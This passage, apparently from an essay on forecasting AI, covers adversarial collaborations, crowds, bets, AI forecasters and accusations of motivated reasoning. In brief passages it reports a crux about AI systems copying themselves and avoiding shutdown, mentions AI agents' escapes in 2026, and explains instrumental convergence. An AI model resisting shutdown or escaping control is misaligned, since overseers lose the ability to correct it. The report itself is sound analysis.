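One outcome won't show whether her corrections were wise. If the boom doesn't come, her corrected forecast of 9% will score 0.008 and her hunch would have scored 0.063. If it does come, the scores will be 0.83 and 0.56. The corrected forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is below 17%. If she keeps both numbers for every question she works on, she can compare their average scores after 50 or 100 questions and see whether the methods work for her.

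## Checks from opponents, crowds, bets and AI forecasters

A forecaster who works alone can't correct for an argument she has never heard or an assumption that everyone she knows shares. Opponents, crowds, betting partners and AI systems can sometimes expose the resulting errors, but each misses some.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 examining one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject specialists. The worried group were all specialists. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The median sceptic put in 80 hours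 and the median worried participant 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

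The sceptics ended up putting the odds of the catastrophe at about 1 to 832, and the worried group put them at about 1 to 4. To move a typical sceptic to the worried group's estimate, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

The participants looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated the chance of catastrophe, the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. A question scored well if the answer would greatly change a person's estimate of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the project's data, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She thought there was a 15% chance of a wave of very damaging cyberattacks by 2030, most of them using AI. But her estimate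 would stay at 3% if this happened, so the question was worthless as a crux for her.

At least half of each group had a much better question than Eve's. In the institute's example of a question that good, a sceptic at 1% would go up to 3.37% if the answer was yes, which had a 20% chance, and down to 0.41% otherwise. A yes would multiply the sceptic's odds by about 3.5. Even four independent results of that strength would multiply them by only about 140, still short of 200.

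The institute also scored questions by how much their answers should narrow a disagreement between two people. As with the signposts for extinction, a question usually helps only if the two people expect different answers.

For example, suppose a worried person at 25% thinks a crux has a 60% chance of resolving yes, and would move to 30% on a yes and 17.5% on a no. A sceptic at 1% thinks a yes has a 20% chance, and would move to 3% on a yes and 0.5% on a no. A yes would widen the gap between them from 24 points to 27, and a no would shrink it to 17. If we put the chance of a yes at 40%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 21 points, so resolving the question should narrow the gap by three points on average.

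The best crux the participants found was whether METR, the evaluation group, or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Resolving it should close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for danger but would take a demonstration seriously. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. As a commenter on the summary pointed out, "avoiding shutdown" might mean renting servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Whether the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 count may depend on such details.

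Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were poor cruxes, although people argue about them constantly. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI do what its developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

### Agreement over a longer period

The groups agreed on a good deal. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

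They disagreed much more about timing. Participants gave the year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected society to have longer to respond, and thought killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. They still took the risk seriously, and one called a 1% risk high.

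A forecaster who thinks her opponents doubt that powerful AI is possible may spend years collecting evidence for something they already believe. She is unlikely to discover this mistake by examining her own reasoning, but talking to them can correct it. Talking is less effective when the two sides start from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

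### Why the gap doesn't reveal a motive

A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried group was biased. If its members are right, he argued, they are among the most important people in history, whereas the superforecasters had little to lose by moving up to 2% or 3%. That is a possible motive, but the superforecasters have one too, since part of their reputation rests on not being carried away by dramatic stories.

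Neither motive is needed to explain the result. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't knowingly disagree if they start with identical priors and each person's estimate and rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it was clearly false here. Two honest people with such different views of history could exchange arguments for eight weeks and still disagree widely, because few arguments about the late 21st century justify a likelihood ratio anywhere near 200.

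Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the institute took as moderate evidence that they hadn't ignored or misunderstood each other. This finding doesn't show whether something other than evidence influenced them. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That could reflect conformity, but the institute thinks it more likely that people would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

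Another commenter proposed a better test of bias. The worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, and the test is whether its members also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Even then, someone who predicts a break with the past may need a longer argument than someone who predicts continuity, because they have more to explain.

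Scientists who work with their opponents change their minds more often, though not as often as one might hope. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scientists could run a study together and learn when each theory held, but nobody can run a study that would settle what AI will do by 2100.

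### The disagreement about economic growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a larger survey to investigate where disagreement comes from. They surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy in each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

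The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet the median forecast in every group was annual growth of only 2.5%. If progress was rapid, experts expected growth of around 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI.

The researchers then used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in people's answers among its sources. Suppose Ann gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance and expects 8% economic growth if it happens, while Ben gives it a 20% chance and expects 3%. Both expect 2% otherwise. Ann's overall forecast is 3.8% and Ben's is 2.2%. If Ben adopted Ann's 30% chance of rapid progress, his forecast would rise only to 2.3%. If he instead adopted her view of its economic effects, his forecast would rise to 3.2%. Most of their disagreement is therefore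 about what capable AI would do to the economy.

Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in the experts' long-run forecasts. An economist who expects modest growth may fully accept that AI will be very capable, so a critic who accuses him of refusing to face the latest benchmark results has probably misidentified their disagreement. The critic would do better to ask why the economist expects offices, regulators and construction sites to adapt slowly to such systems.

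The differences between the groups were also small compared with the differences within them, which is further evidence that working for an AI company doesn't strongly distort forecasts of this kind.

### What averaging leaves in

Averaging many forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, but it cancels only independent errors, so it doesn't correct a bias that all the forecasters share.

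Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and five people estimate it at 12%, 16%, 20%, 22% and 30%. Individually they are off by up to 10 points, but their average is 20%. If all five hope the event will happen, and this hope adds 10 points to each estimate, their average becomes 30%. The average of a hundred such people would usually be within about a point or two of 30%, so it would look reliable despite being about 10 points too high.

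Adding people with the opposite wish can cancel a crowd's bias if the two groups are the same size. Suppose an unbiased forecast would be 20%, believers add 10 points and doubters subtract 10. A crowd with equal numbers of both would average 20%, but a crowd that is four fifths believers would average 26%. People who answer questions about AI on a forecasting site mostly do so because the subject interests them, and nobody knows the proportion of believers to doubters among them.

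A crowd can share biases other than wishful thinking. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that unusually pessimistic people may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and that their work may never show them they are too pessimistic. Superforecasters who are too optimistic should find out when their short-range forecasts fail. This is a reason to trust superforecasters more than these experts, but a weaker one on AI, where superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress.

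The combined forecast also depends on the averaging method. If we treat each group in the adversarial collaboration as one forecaster, the ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds, another standard method, gives 1.7%. Both methods are defensible, so someone who wants a high or low number can choose between them after seeing the results. It's safer to choose the method beforehand, and to report the two groups separately when they are this far apart.

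### Bets and markets

A bet makes it expensive to say something you don't believe. A columnist who calls AI a fad loses nothing if he is proved wrong in five years, but he may think harder before staking a month's salary on it. To agree on terms, both sides also have to say exactly what they mean.

Having money at stake does less to correct a forecast when people have mistaken their wishes for evidence, because they will bet on an inflated forecast they sincerely believe. In Mayraz's experiment with farmers and bakers, larger bonuses for accuracy didn't reduce wishful thinking.

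Betting markets can help correct motivated reasoning because other people can profit by betting against it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some AI milestone happens, and enthusiasts have pushed its price to 60 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% can buy the opposite contract for 40 cents and expect an average payout of 60 cents. If enough people do the same, the price of the first contract falls.

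That works if the question is resolved within a year, when her expected return is 50%. If she has to wait 20 years, the same 50% is about 2% a year, and she might do better with a savings account. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, she has little reason to correct the price, so it can stay wrong for a long time.

Catastrophe is even harder to bet on, because nobody can collect after human extinction. A contract that pays only in that case would sell for close to zero even if everyone expected extinction.

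In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to solve this by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky, the worried side, $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky gains from these terms on average only if the chance of disaster is above 50%. But he also had the use of the $100 for 13 years, and repaying double after that time is equivalent to borrowing at 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the break-even chance falls to about 35%. If he would otherwise have used a credit card, he could have accepted the bet while believing that AI was perfectly safe. Caplan gets a good return if the world survives and Yudkowsky pays. The bet shows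 that both men would commit publicly to their views, but we can infer little from it about the probabilities they hold.

People may also bet for reasons other than belief. A translator who fears losing her job could bet on rapid AI progress as insurance, even if she thinks it unlikely. Markets are also poorly suited to "what if" questions. Alexander notes that a market on what will follow a policy has to refund everyone if the government never adopts it. If the government does adopt it, the market pays out on what happened, which doesn't show whether the policy caused it.

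### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster has no investments or friendships that could bias its forecasts. It can answer hundreds of questions in the time a team of people needs for one. By late 2026, the best ones were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that close within months.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported an earlier round in which superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company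 Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which no system had done before.

Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional human forecasters on new questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the humans'. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −0.26 that summer, which is a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

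Crowds of bots have the same problems as other crowds. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, far worse than the top ten, perhaps because the weaker bots made similar mistakes.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that humans made in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also says that many of the platform questions are easy to look up and that AI may be copying market prices. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

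Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but readers can check most of its objections without considering that interest. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and becoming less reliable, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Copying is a serious problem for anyone using AI as an independent check on a market. Good Judgment's appeal to Metaculus is out of date, however. It said the professionals had won every contest there "by a large margin", but by the summer that margin had disappeared.

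Some people on the other side have interests too. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in an unfinished Metaculus tournament open to humans. He discloses that he works with an AI forecasting company, and he calls such results exhibitions rather than strict contests.

These results are little evidence of how well AI would answer questions about 2050. They also leave open how well it handles conditional questions, such as what would happen to employment if governments slowed AI development. Alexander reports that in the institute's tests in about 2025, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. To test forecasts about causes, the institute is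 using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

### The same data under different labels

AI systems can treat evidence unevenly even without a financial stake. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang gave four AI agents invented data and changed only the labels. In the medical task, the agents used 20,000 health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Some agents read that the exposure was alcohol, some that it was a COVID-19 vaccine, and others only that it was "X". All four had earlier rated alcohol a more likely cause of this cancer than the vaccine.

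The exposure in the data caused cancer. An agent could hide much of the harm by adjusting for visits to the doctor after the exposure. This is a mistake because the exposure may have caused those visits, so adjusting for them can remove part of its effect. Claude Opus 4.8 chose this kind of analysis in 6% of its runs when the exposure was labelled as alcohol and in 66% when it was labelled as the vaccine. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 40% and 72%.

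A strong prior could explain some of this, since an honest analyst might expect alcohol and vaccines to affect people differently. So Yang created a second set of data in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. With this data, GLM-5.2 made the mistake in 20% of the alcohol runs and in none of the vaccine runs. A fixed belief about how each exposure works should have produced the same difference both times. Instead, the agent tended to make the mistake when it led to the expected answer.

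Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. He uses the term for protecting an existing belief, which is closer to what Kahan calls confirmation bias. The experiment doesn't show that the agents wanted anything. The evidence was weaker in a forecasting task about a possible invasion. The agents gave the attacker a better chance when the countries were labeled Turkey and Cyprus than when they were labeled China and Taiwan, but that could reflect their priors alone.

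One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, was largely consistent and often applied a fixed rule regardless of the result. Clearer instructions made GLM-5.2 more consistent. With the original instructions, it found harm 88 percentage points more often for alcohol than for the vaccine. The gap fell to 54 points when Yang specified which effect to measure and which records came after the exposure.

### Wishes in the prompt

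A person who consults an AI forecaster can also bias it through the prompt. Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives to its own bots, which include a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for its usual questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament resolved to no. But when the question is whether AI will transform the economy by 2035, the reminder gives the model the same assumption that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from. A prompt that begins "given the exponential progress of AI" would give it the opposite assumption.

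Background material can have the same effect. A user who pastes in three articles about failed AI projects has chosen the evidence, even if she words the question neutrally. She can also ask repeatedly and keep the highest answer. If a model's answers average 20% with a standard deviation of five points, the highest of ten will be about 28% on average.

She can reduce these effects by settling the wording and the number of attempts before seeing any answers, and by averaging all the results. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to make the strongest case for a high probability and then attack every argument in it. The side that comes last may have an advantage, so she could run the prompt in both orders.

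She could also ask an opponent to write a second version of the prompt with different background material. If the model's forecast is 12% with his version and 30% with hers, she can't present the 30% as independent support for her view.

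## When an accusation of motivated reasoning is a fair argument

People who suspect a motive behind a forecast often discuss the motive and never address the forecast itself. C. S. Lewis met this habit so often that he named it Bulverism. In an essay from the 1940s, excerpted by Futility Closet (2023), he complains that people assume without discussion that a man is wrong and then explain "how he became so silly". The name comes from a character he invented, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother told his father that he said so only because he was a man, and Ezekiel concluded that you can win an argument without refuting anything.

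Lewis's example is a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. A critic may suspect wishful thinking, but has to check the man's arithmetic to find out whether he is right. If the sum is correct, the man has the money, however much he wanted it. If the critic finds a mistake, it makes sense to ask what caused it, and wishful thinking may be the answer.

Philosophers call the underlying mistake the genetic fallacy: judging a claim false because of how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though dreams are a poor source of chemistry.

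Lewis also noticed that Bulverists exempt themselves. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that they try to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons" and that they themselves have reasons and not causes. In arguments about AI, people usually attribute their own side's views to studying the benchmarks and the other side's views to emotional needs.

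His advice is harder to follow with a forecast than with a bank balance. Anyone with the statements can add up an account, but few people can judge whether a new training method will lead an AI system to deceive its developers, and those few disagree. Everyone else has to decide whom to believe, and a speaker's motives are relevant to that decision.

### How much a motive takes off a warning

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then an engineer who worked on it warns her that it is. She thinks the engineer had a 60% chance of giving this warning if the system is dangerous and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises her estimate to 43%.

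She then learns that the engineer sells security software and that the warning helps sales. If this interest doubles the chance of a false warning but doesn't change the chance of a true one, the ratio falls to 1.5 and her estimate falls to 27%. If the engineer would have given the warning whatever the system was like, the warning is not evidence and her estimate returns to 20%.

| The engineer | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there isn't | Ratio | Reader's estimate |
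|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Gains from warning | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Would warn regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Loses by warning | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

So an accuser can at most bring the reader's estimate from 43% back to 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the engineer is more likely to warn about a safe system than about a dangerous one, and a wish to sell software doesn't have that effect. People often overlook this and treat an exposed motive as proof that the danger is imaginary.

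She could end up below 20% if that figure already depended on earlier warnings from people with the same interest. Suppose she was at about 8% until one of them gave a warning that she also treated as 3-to-1 evidence. If she decides that this person would have given the warning regardless, she should go back to 8%.

How much to discount a warning from someone with a stake in the issue depends on how the stake changes their rate of true warnings as well as false ones. Suppose a talkative engineer has a 60% chance of warning about a dangerous system and a 20% chance of warning about a safe one, while a reserved colleague has chances of 30% and 10%. Both are three times as likely to warn about a dangerous system as about a safe one, so their warnings are equally strong evidence. Showing that someone earns a living by talking about AI risk therefore isn't enough to show that their warnings are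 weaker evidence.

The last row of the table describes someone who would lose money by speaking, such as an employee with shares. If the prospect of that loss halves the chance of a false warning, the reader's estimate should rise to 60%. But it may also keep half of the people with a true warning from speaking, which would bring the ratio back to 3.

Reassurance works the same way in reverse. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, and a disinterested expert says it is safe. If the expert is a third as likely to say this when the system is dangerous as when it is safe, the reader should lower her estimate to about 8%. If the expert instead has an interest that doubles the chance of a false reassurance, she should lower it only to about 14%.

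A motive is not a reason to reject an argument that the reader can check. If an engineer who sells security products publishes a program that makes a system leak passwords, another specialist can run it, and the engineer's sales don't affect the result. The motive is still a reason to ask what the engineer left out, such as 50 other tests in which nothing happened. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) describes a similar problem for jurors in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. Jurors know that a lawyer looks for experts who will help her side, so they may discount the testimony even if each expert is honest.

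A single speaker may offer both testimony and argument. When Jacob Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, some people described him as a Democratic operative. Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they had no real evidence. Marcus thinks the extinction forecast is absurd, but he points out that Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so Coxon could report what people there were thinking. Outsiders have to take that report on trust, so evidence of a political motive would weaken it. Such a motive would not affect the arguments for extinction, which other people had published years earlier.

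### Debunking arguments

Philosophers have studied a more ambitious accusation, that a person should be less confident in a belief because of how they came to hold it. A debunking argument of this kind has two premises. The first is that the person holds the belief because of some influence, such as their upbringing or first job. The second is that this influence has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. The argument avoids the genetic fallacy because its conclusion is only that the belief lacks support, which leaves open whether it is true.

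The political philosopher G. A. Cohen recalled that, as a graduate student at Oxford, he came to accept a sharp distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Students at Harvard mostly learned to reject it. Cohen suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this bothered him.

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that discoveries like Cohen's have much force of their own. Cohen's discovery draws attention to the clever, well-informed people at Harvard who rejected his view. Their disagreement is a reason for doubt, but it would be just as strong a reason if Cohen knew nothing about the origin of his belief.

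The argument also threatens to undermine almost every belief. Someone born in the tenth century would have thought that the Sun goes round the Earth, so your date of birth explains why you don't, yet it has no bearing on astronomy. Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), traces the problem to a demand that people set aside everything an influence might have affected and then show that they are reliable. Nobody could meet that demand, since you can't vouch for your senses without using them. She proposes a weaker rule, that people should revise a belief if they have good reason, independent of the thinking in dispute, to think they are mistaken, but not merely because they lack proof of their own reliability.

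Suppose a lottery assigns 100 students to flats, half with people who expect AGI before 2035 and half with people who expect it later. A year later, every student agrees with their flatmate. Only half of them can be right, so a student who learns this has good reason to think that her way of reaching a view on AGI works no better than tossing a coin. It doesn't help that she still finds the arguments she heard convincing, because the students in the other flats feel the same about theirs. If 80 of the 100 had ended up with the same view whoever they lived with, she would have much less reason to doubt her way of reaching it.

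A debunker therefore needs some evidence that an influence leads people into error, not just evidence that the influence exists or that the person would have thought differently without it.

### Stories that fit either answer

Many accusations of motivated reasoning would fit whatever the person had said. If a researcher at an AI company raises her estimate of the risk of catastrophe, a critic can say that she wants her worried colleagues to approve of her, and if she lowers it, that she is protecting her shares. Neither explanation is evidence of bias, because the critic could say the same things about an honest researcher.

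Some accusations of motivated reasoning can be made against either side. A critic might say that people fear AI because they want their lives to matter, or that people dismiss it because they want their expertise to stay valuable. Each may be true of someone, but together they give no reason to move toward either view unless one motive is stronger or more common than the other.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) responds to accusations on X that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the accusation for reasons of their own, though he grants that many well-funded groups are also trying to publicise the risks. If both sides are right about each other's funding, a reader should give less weight to what either says, but has no reason yet to favour one of them. Even if one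 side turned out to spend ten times as much, the reader would still need to know how many of its speakers would have said something else without the money.

Some people accuse an opponent of bias without any account of what caused it. Ballantyne describes reasoning that goes roughly like this: I am right, so my opponent is wrong. She is as clever and well informed as I am, and she hasn't made a slip, so she must be biased. This is a form of Bulverism, and anyone can use it against anyone, including people who know far more than they do. It would excuse them from ever changing their minds.

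Explaining a claim by the speaker's motive is informative when the explanation rules something out. Alexander tested the claim that AI companies invented the danger of AI to help themselves by checking whether their leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies.

### The accuser's blind spot

In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. In one of their studies, most students rated themselves better than the average student on several personal qualities. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way. Among the students who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings had been accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest.

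Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's. People who saw less difference between their own bias and that of others were no better at avoiding the biases.

Ballantyne reviews several explanations for why people see more bias in others than in themselves. People judge others by their actions but judge themselves by introspection, where they find no trace of most biases but do remember trying hard to be fair. When Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave observers detailed reports of other people's thoughts, the observers believed the reports but still rated those people as more biased than themselves. People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so they infer that a well-informed person who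 disagrees must have some motive. In a 2005 study by Glenn Reeder and colleagues, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the American president than supporters did.

Ballantyne compares an accuser to a pilot at high altitude. The pilot knows that a lack of oxygen can ruin her judgment without her noticing, so she can't trust her fuel calculation just because it still looks right when she redoes it. She needs an instrument that measures oxygen. A forecaster's nearest equivalent is a scored record of her forecasts in which she noted beforehand which answers she hoped for.

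He concludes that we can rarely dismiss our opponents as biased and should therefore be less sure of our controversial views. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and an equally well-informed doubter gives it 2%. If she dismisses him as biased, she stays at 30%. If she gives his view the same weight as her own and averages the logarithms of their odds, she drops to about 9%. Dismissing him keeps her estimate 21 percentage points higher, and she should ask whether she has enough evidence of his bias to justify that difference.

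An accuser with a blind spot for his own bias may still be right about his opponent's, because people's behavior is usually better evidence of bias than their introspection. But accusers also tend to overestimate bias in others. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married couples how responsible each spouse was for the good and the bad in their shared life. People expected their spouses to claim too much responsibility for the good and too little for the bad, but the spouses tended to claim too much for both.

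An accusation can also do harm before anyone has shown it to be true. Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018) gave people scientific claims with various criticisms. Alleging that the scientist had a conflict of interest weakened belief in the claim about as much as criticising the evidence or alleging fraud. Some reduction is reasonable when people are relying on the scientist's word. But a conflict of interest is far more common than fraud and much less serious, so it should reduce belief by less.

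Accusing an opponent of motivated reasoning probably won't change their mind. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied students who played the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to agree on a settlement. Students who first read about self-serving bias expected to find it in their opponent, but didn't correct their own view of the case. When students were instead asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs without the exercise. Nobody had accused these students of bias, and a personal accusation might well make people more defensive. Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found that people who think an opponent is biased prefer to fight rather than cooperate, which suggests that the accused may also choose to fight if they start to suspect the accuser of bias.

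### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about AI in public from September to November 2026, and both mixed arguments with remarks about people. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, saying he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined. He wrote that formal debates reward clever insults and depend on the audience, and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He apologised for any accidental offence, but denied that he had ever publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". He still thinks that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, such as an AI turning human bodies into paperclips.

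Alexander had objected to what Pinker had said, or repeated from others, about people who fear AI as a group. Pinker replied that he had never insulted Alexander, which doesn't quite address the objection. Both statements could be accurate, and readers would learn nothing about AI from finding out whether they are.

Some of Pinker's earlier remarks combine an argument with a jab. In a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit is building long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions. This criticism is an argument because anyone can take a published case for doom, list its assumptions and put a probability on each. The remark about membership is about the people, and is relevant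 only to a reader who was counting their views as independent evidence.

In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Steven Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He was claiming that intelligence in a machine doesn't bring ambition with it, though the phrase also sounds like a remark about the men who worry about AI. A commenter in the discussion titled *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off. If that argument is correct, an AI could be dangerous without any desire to dominate. The two sides can debate whether it is correct without discussing the sex of the people who worry about AI.

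Alexander replied on 6 October in a letter that promised to answer Pinker's arguments before "directly impugning your honor". Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a quantity that rises from animals through humans to superintelligence. Alexander answered that abilities tend to rise together. Animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts. Since each generation of models has been better than the last, he sees no reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability.

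Alexander has the stronger case on whether AI will keep improving across many tasks, because the last few years have supported his view. His evidence is less relevant to Pinker's point about experiments, since an AI that is better than people at every mental test might still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial.

Before calling Pinker stubborn, Alexander listed Pinker's mistakes from 2019, 2022 and 2023, following Lewis's rule of showing the error before explaining it. In 2023, for example, Pinker had noted that AI systems couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. But someone who honestly held a mistaken theory of intelligence would have made the same mistakes. To show stubbornness, Alexander would need other evidence, such as Pinker judging forecasters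 in other fields by a stricter standard than he applies to himself.

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander had put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Hollis Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in the style of the novelist. This is a debunking claim, and it would apply equally well to an estimate near zero. Alexander gave the two figures in different essays, so Pinker could strengthen the claim by looking for new evidence that would explain the change. If he found none, the change might well reflect a mood.

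According to Robbins, both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. They disagree about what kind of thing AI is and how likely the worst outcome is, and their comments about each other's manners don't help settle either question.

### The charge of denialism

People who expect a great deal from AI sometimes call those who don't "denialists". The word implies that the evidence is too strong for an informed person to reject honestly. Ballantyne accepts that such cases exist and cites the Flat Earth Society, some of whose members are clever and know about the photographs from space. But he thinks that in most disagreements people care about, neither side has evidence that strong. So whether "denial" is fair depends on which claim a person is accused of denying.

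Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of an AI company, calls it "wishful thinking" to see AI as just another technology boom. In the same passage of his essay *The Rise of AI Denialism*, which Bender (2026) reproduces in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, he predicts that AI agents will soon be part of every aspect of life. He says that this future is the reason for the staggering investment in AI. But the investment only shows what investors expect, and they expected a lot from railways and dot-com companies too. He also claims that denial makes it harder to prepare, which could be true, but only if the changes he predicts are coming.

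In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk distinguishes three opinions that he regards as denial. One is that AI is incompetent, which he says anyone can disprove by using it. He is largely right, and the evidence is much stronger now that AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. A person who has seen these results and still says AI can't do anything difficult comes close to the flat-earth case. Mounk concedes that chatbots still do some things badly, such as finding a half-remembered quotation without inventing one.

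Some people also say that AI is only a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Mounk replies that if a machine does in a moment what used to take skilled people weeks, it will change the world however it works. That is a good answer to anyone who uses the phrase to predict that AI will have little effect. But people can also use the phrase to mean just that AI doesn't understand words, and they can believe this while accepting everything the machines do.

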